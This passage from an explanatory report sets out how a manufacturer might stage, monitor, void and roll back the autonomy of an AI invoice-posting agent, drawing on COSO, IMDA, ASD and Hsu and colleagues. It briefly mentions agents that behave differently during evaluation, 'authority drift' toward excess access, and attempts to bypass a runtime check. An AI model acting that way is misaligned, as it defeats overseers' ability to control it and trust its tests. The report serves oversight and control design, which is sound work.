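| Runtime check | None | Every bypass attempt failed, and it refused invoices when a source was offline | Pass |
| Records | 125 of 175 answers missing | No gaps in a new sample of 25 | Pass |
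| Serious faults | Not tested | Two duplicate postings, then none in 300 new outage tests | Pass |
| Route back | Not tested | Postings reverse correctly, but payments and bank-detail changes have no reliable route | Narrows |
| Error rate | 500 selected cases | 9 wrong postings in 21,000 shadow cases within the claim, and too few service invoices | Narrows |
| Human review | Not tested | Reviewers caught 8 of 10 changed accounts, up from 2 | Narrows |
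| Return to manual work | Staff still did most of the work | Five clerks posted 700 invoices in a day | Pass |
| False blocks and queues | Not counted | The check stopped 4% of valid invoices, mostly because of late receipts | Fix in production |

The 21,000 cases are the 70% of shadow invoices that fell within the written claim. If they are independent, nine errors put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 0.075%, below the 0.1% that seemed reasonable for posting. The errors came from nine different suppliers, so a single badly read layout does not explain them.

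The company asked for four permissions, and the verdict is different for each.

The agent may post matched invoices automatically, starting with a small share, because clerks can reverse a wrong entry, the error bound is low enough, and staff still check postings before payment.

The agent may propose payments, but people release them. One payment run is worth about $9 million, far above any sensible loss limit, and the company may not get the money back. The January 2026 framework for agents from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also lists payments among the irreversible actions for which organizations should consider requiring human approval. That approval won't mean much if the treasury employee has only six seconds per invoice, so the fixed check should clear the routine cases and leave the flagged ones to that employee.

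People continue to handle changes to bank details, and the agent only forwards each request to the vendor master manager. The supplier holds the evidence that a request is genuine, so a more capable model would not change this decision. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* describes similar limits on an IT support agent at Dayos, an automation company. The agent resets passwords by itself, proposes moderate-severity fixes for a person to approve, and may not modify permissions.

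Small purchase orders may go out automatically, but only to approved suppliers that have agreed to a right to cancel, which the company has tested. The pilot agent never raised an order, so this permission needs its own claim, login and owner, and the agent starts by drafting orders. If buyers send 300 drafts without correcting the supplier, quantity or price, the agent could begin sending catalog orders of up to $1,000. The company asked for $10,000, but that limit would let through too many small, plausible mistakes. With a cap of $5,000 a day, and if the company detects errors within two days, the agent could wrongly commit at most $10,000. BCG suggests a fixed format for a purchasing agent's requests that accepts only valid supplier IDs and currencies, caps the amount and blocks free text.

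### Changing a threshold after launch

The quickest way to get more work out of a live agent is to loosen a threshold. COSO warns of "threshold creep," which leads a company to automate too much. In its example of good practice, an agent posts a reconciliation item only if its confidence in the match exceeds a threshold that the company has validated and the item triggers no policy exception. Everything else goes into a queue with enough context for a person to review it. Any change to the threshold requires approvals, logged evidence and a follow-up sample. COSO also wants regular monitoring for changes in the model's behavior.

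COSO gives no figures, so suppose the manufacturer wants to lower its threshold from 95% to 90%. This would take 1,500 invoices a month out of the clerks' queue and save 75 hours. The clerks have already decided on invoices like these, so the manufacturer can compare their decisions with the agent's proposals before it changes the threshold.

| Agent's confidence | Invoices a month | Wrong proposals | Error rate |
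|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 14,000 | 6 | 0.04% |
| 90% to 95% | 1,500 | 6 | 0.40% |
| Both groups | 15,500 | 12 | 0.08% |

The combined rate still looks acceptable, but the new group's error rate is about nine times as high. The company should judge the change by the error rate of the invoices it would add, because an average over all postings could hide several such changes in a row. The sample taken after the change should also come from the new group, because a random sample of 300 from all 15,500 postings would include only about 29 from that group.

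### Releasing the agent in stages

Even after a good shadow run, the agent should not start with all 14,000 eligible invoices. It has not yet posted to the live ledger at volume, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. They recommend widening an agent's access in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand it or roll it back. The manufacturer's posting agent could go through four stages.

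| Stage | Amount per invoice | Suppliers | Entity | Share of all invoices | Evidence that opens the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $1,000 | 100 long-standing ones | Main company | 5% (1,000 a month) | All six blocking criteria pass |
| 2 | Up to $10,000 | The same 100 | Main company | 15% (3,000 a month) | Clerks check 1,000 postings, including a month-end, and find no duplicate or wrong supplier |
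| 3 | Up to $10,000 | All within the claim | Main company | 55% (11,000 a month) | Clerks get the same result for 3,000 postings |
| 4 | Up to $10,000 | All within the claim | Main company and an acquired business | 70% (14,000 a month) | The agent makes no more errors than clerks, and does well in a shadow run on the acquired business's invoices |

Each new stage extends only one limit on what the agent can handle, first the amount, then the suppliers, then the entity. If errors rise, the company knows which change to investigate. The acquired business comes last because its supplier records and invoice layouts differ most from those the agent has handled.

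Stage 3 nearly quadruples the volume, so the company can open it gradually. For the first month, the runtime check could send a random half of the eligible invoices to the agent and the rest to clerks. Because the split is random, the company can fairly compare the agent's error rate with the clerks'.

The early stages save little labor. Posting 1,000 invoices by hand takes 50 hours, and checking the agent's postings at two minutes each takes 33 hours. A project team under pressure will want to skip these checks, so before the first stage begins, the written claim should state what evidence each stage requires.

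When GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds the government's digital services, began introducing coding agents, it limited them to its own employees and low-risk systems, with no external tools. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann, GovTech used this phase to build central logging and monitoring, test its guardrails against attacks and reduce the mental load on the people approving actions. The firm's summary gives no incident figures, and coding differs from payables, but a finance team could follow the same sequence.

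### Changes that void an approval

An approval covers one deployment, but deployments change over time. Hsu and colleagues give every Profile an invalidation list, which sorts changes into those that void the Profile, those that call for partial retesting and those that are cosmetic. In their examples, a Profile lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. They also mention a stricter option, in which the Profile lapses after a set number of days unless someone renews it.

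For the manufacturer, the list could look like this.

| Change | Effect | Before the agent resumes |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Void | Repeat the fault tests and compare with the old version on the same invoices |
| New tool | Void | List what the tool can do, then repeat the tests of rights and out-of-scope requests |
| Wider credentials | Void | Export the rights again and look for forbidden pairs |
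| New owner | Void | The new owner signs the claim and repeats the stop |
| Looser threshold | Partial retest | Check the group of invoices it adds |
| New layout from a large supplier | Partial retest | Test that supplier's invoices |
| New color scheme on the approval screen | None | Nothing |

Using partial retests is a matter of judgment, because Hsu and colleagues list the choice between full and limited retesting as an open research question.

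They illustrate the process with an invented bank whose agent handles payment exceptions. When the vendor releases a new model version, the bank suspends the Profile until a retest, and its governance committee sees the change in its inventory the same day. This is safe, but if a vendor updated its model every month and each retest took two weeks, the agent would be out of use about half the time.

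The manufacturer can avoid most of this by requiring in the contract that the old version stay available. The new version then runs in shadow while the old one keeps posting. BCG recommends this, along with a tested plan for returning to the old version. COSO describes a similar step for a model that monitors expenses, in which people test a retrained version side by side with its predecessor before it goes live, and both the control owner and the reviewers sign off.

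An agent's access can change without an update. In *The Agentic AI Readiness Gap*, Shah (2026), who leads generative AI work at the IT services firm R Systems, describes "authority drift," in which an agent with a narrow task gradually gains access to more systems than it needs. Comparing the agent's rights with the written claim every month would reveal this drift.

The company's suppliers can change too. In one of COSO's cases, a system estimated monthly expenses from past invoices and did not account for a supplier's switch to quarterly billing. Staff found the missing expense in a month-end check, and the close took longer as a result. No invalidation list would have covered this, because nothing about the system had changed.

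### Metrics that trigger a step back

For automated posting, COSO suggests tracking reversals, overrides and how long exceptions wait. It also recommends agreeing in advance on what will trigger retraining, reconfiguration or a return to an earlier version. The limits below are invented.

| Metric | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate posting, or posting to the wrong supplier | One | Stop posting and find the cause |
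| Ledger entry that bypassed the runtime check | One | Stop posting and change the agent's credentials |
| Postings that clerks later reverse | Above 0.5% for two weeks in a row | Return to the previous stage |
| Exceptions open for more than three days | More than 200 | Halve the agent's volume |
| Inserted errors that reviewers catch | Below 60% | Send fewer cases to each reviewer and retest |

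Percentages are misleading at low volume. At stage 1 the agent posts about 250 invoices a week, so two reversals would exceed 0.5%. The company should investigate individual reversals at that stage and start using the percentage later.

A low reversal rate may also mean that nobody is checking the postings. COSO recommends periodically redoing automated reconciliations by hand, and the manufacturer could do this for 100 randomly chosen postings a month.

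Software should apply the most urgent responses, because people may react too slowly. In one deployment that Shah describes, a single retry during a slowdown produced nearly 400 duplicate approval requests before anyone noticed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. A supervisor should also be able to move the agent back a stage without a meeting, but returning it to the later stage should require the full evidence for that stage.

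### Going back to manual work

Withdrawing autonomy is realistic only if people can take over the agent's work. At stage 4, posting the agent's 700 invoices a day by hand takes 35 hours, or five clerks working seven hours each. If the company has kept only two clerks free for this, they can post 280 a day, and the backlog grows by 420. After one working week, 2,100 invoices are waiting.

The company doesn't need to keep five people idle. If most suppliers allow 30 days for payment, clerks can post the invoices due soonest and leave the rest for a week or two, though the company would lose some early-payment discounts. Staff from other finance teams could help if they have logins, know the matching rules and have practiced recently. IMDA asks organizations to make sure the people who use agents keep their foundational skills.

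To test whether this works, the manufacturer could switch off the agent's posting for one day each quarter, without warning, and have clerks take over. It should record how many invoices they post, how many they get wrong and whether anyone's access has lapsed. Some invoices will be half-finished when the agent stops, so the clerks have to check the ledger before posting them again. If the clerks can handle only 400 invoices a day, the manufacturer should hold the agent at roughly that volume, train more people or accept the backlog in writing.

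### From one agent to hundreds

A company that succeeds with one agent will usually want more, and assessing each separately soon becomes impractical. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, where 20,000 employees are building agents on a shared platform, and the payments company Stripe, whose platform connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. If a company had 200 agents and had to renew each one's approval every month, even two-hour renewals would take 400 hours a month.

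Hsu and colleagues propose assessing the platform itself through a Platform Baseline Profile, which sets a ceiling on what any agent built there can do. No agent may exceed a stated autonomy tier without passing a set approval step, certain actions are unavailable in the software, and no session can reach data outside its authorized context. A single agent that breaks the ceiling disproves the claim. To qualify, a platform needs six properties:

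- an autonomy ceiling that software enforces
- a closed, versioned list of tools and skills, with standards for adding new ones
- a permanent record of the permissions in force in each session
- technical separation of data
- version control over the platform's components
- a map of which agents depend on which components

Each agent's Profile then refers to the platform's Profile and inherits its controls. An independent assessor can verify the platform once, while software generates basic Profiles for the agents from their settings. Riskier agents get further testing. This arrangement saves a great deal of work, but the platform's Profile covers only containment, so an agent could put every invoice in the wrong account and still stay within all the platform's limits.

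If the platform's claim becomes void, so does every Profile that inherits it. Hsu and colleagues warn that a compromised tool or an overly broad credential template would affect every agent at once without appearing in any individual Profile. Suppose 200 agents each have a 1% chance of a serious fault. If the faults are independent, the company can expect about two faulty agents. If all the faults would come from one shared template, there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 200. The average is the same, but no finance department has enough staff to take over the work of 200 agents at once.

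A company can limit this risk by updating a few low-risk agents first and by capping the total value that all its agents can move. The map of dependencies also lets it suspend only the agents that use a faulty tool. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the approach concentrates risk and that nobody has yet worked out how to run hostile tests across so many agents. The manufacturer has one agent for invoices and perhaps another for purchasing, so it does not need a platform Profile yet.

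### Whether to move sooner or wait

The argument for moving sooner is that caution also has disadvantages. Hsu and colleagues argue that companies are adopting agents more slowly than the technology warrants because outsiders cannot easily assess them. BCG says that agents can speed up business processes by 30% to 50% and reduce human error, and that early adopters will gain a competitive edge. Its figures are weak evidence because it bases them on its own experience, does not explain its method and sells this kind of project. GovTech's experience better supports the argument that controls improve with use, because GovTech learned from its first phase what to fix.

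People also make mistakes, and shadow running lets a company count them. Suppose clerks got 60 of the manufacturer's 21,000 shadow cases wrong and the agent got nine wrong. At 14,000 invoices a month, clerks would make 40 wrong postings and the agent would make six. The comparison misses any error that both made. It is also a poor guide to severity, because clerks' mistakes tend to be scattered, while one bad setting can make the agent repeat a mistake thousands of times.

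The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make the clearest case for waiting. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they want organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritize resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped before giving it to an agent. Their guidance covers critical infrastructure as well as ordinary business and offers no measured failure rates, so it may be too strict for reversible bookkeeping. Hsu and colleagues add that a serious incident at a regulated institution could prompt blunt rules that hold back useful agents elsewhere.

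For the manufacturer, the answer depends on the action. If an hour of a clerk's time costs $40, each month's delay in automating the 14,000 postings costs about $28,000, before subtracting the cost of checking them. The treasury employee spends about 35 hours a month releasing payments, so automating that step would save about $1,400 a month and expose $9 million in each run. The company therefore has good reason to automate posting as soon as the agent meets the blocking criteria, but almost no reason to hurry with payments.

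Starting small may also be faster. BCG describes a company that tried to give every employee an AI assistant and made slow progress. It switched to a single agent for vendor onboarding, and within three months onboarding took 40% less time. At the manufacturer, such an agent could collect a new supplier's documents, but a person would still verify the bank account.
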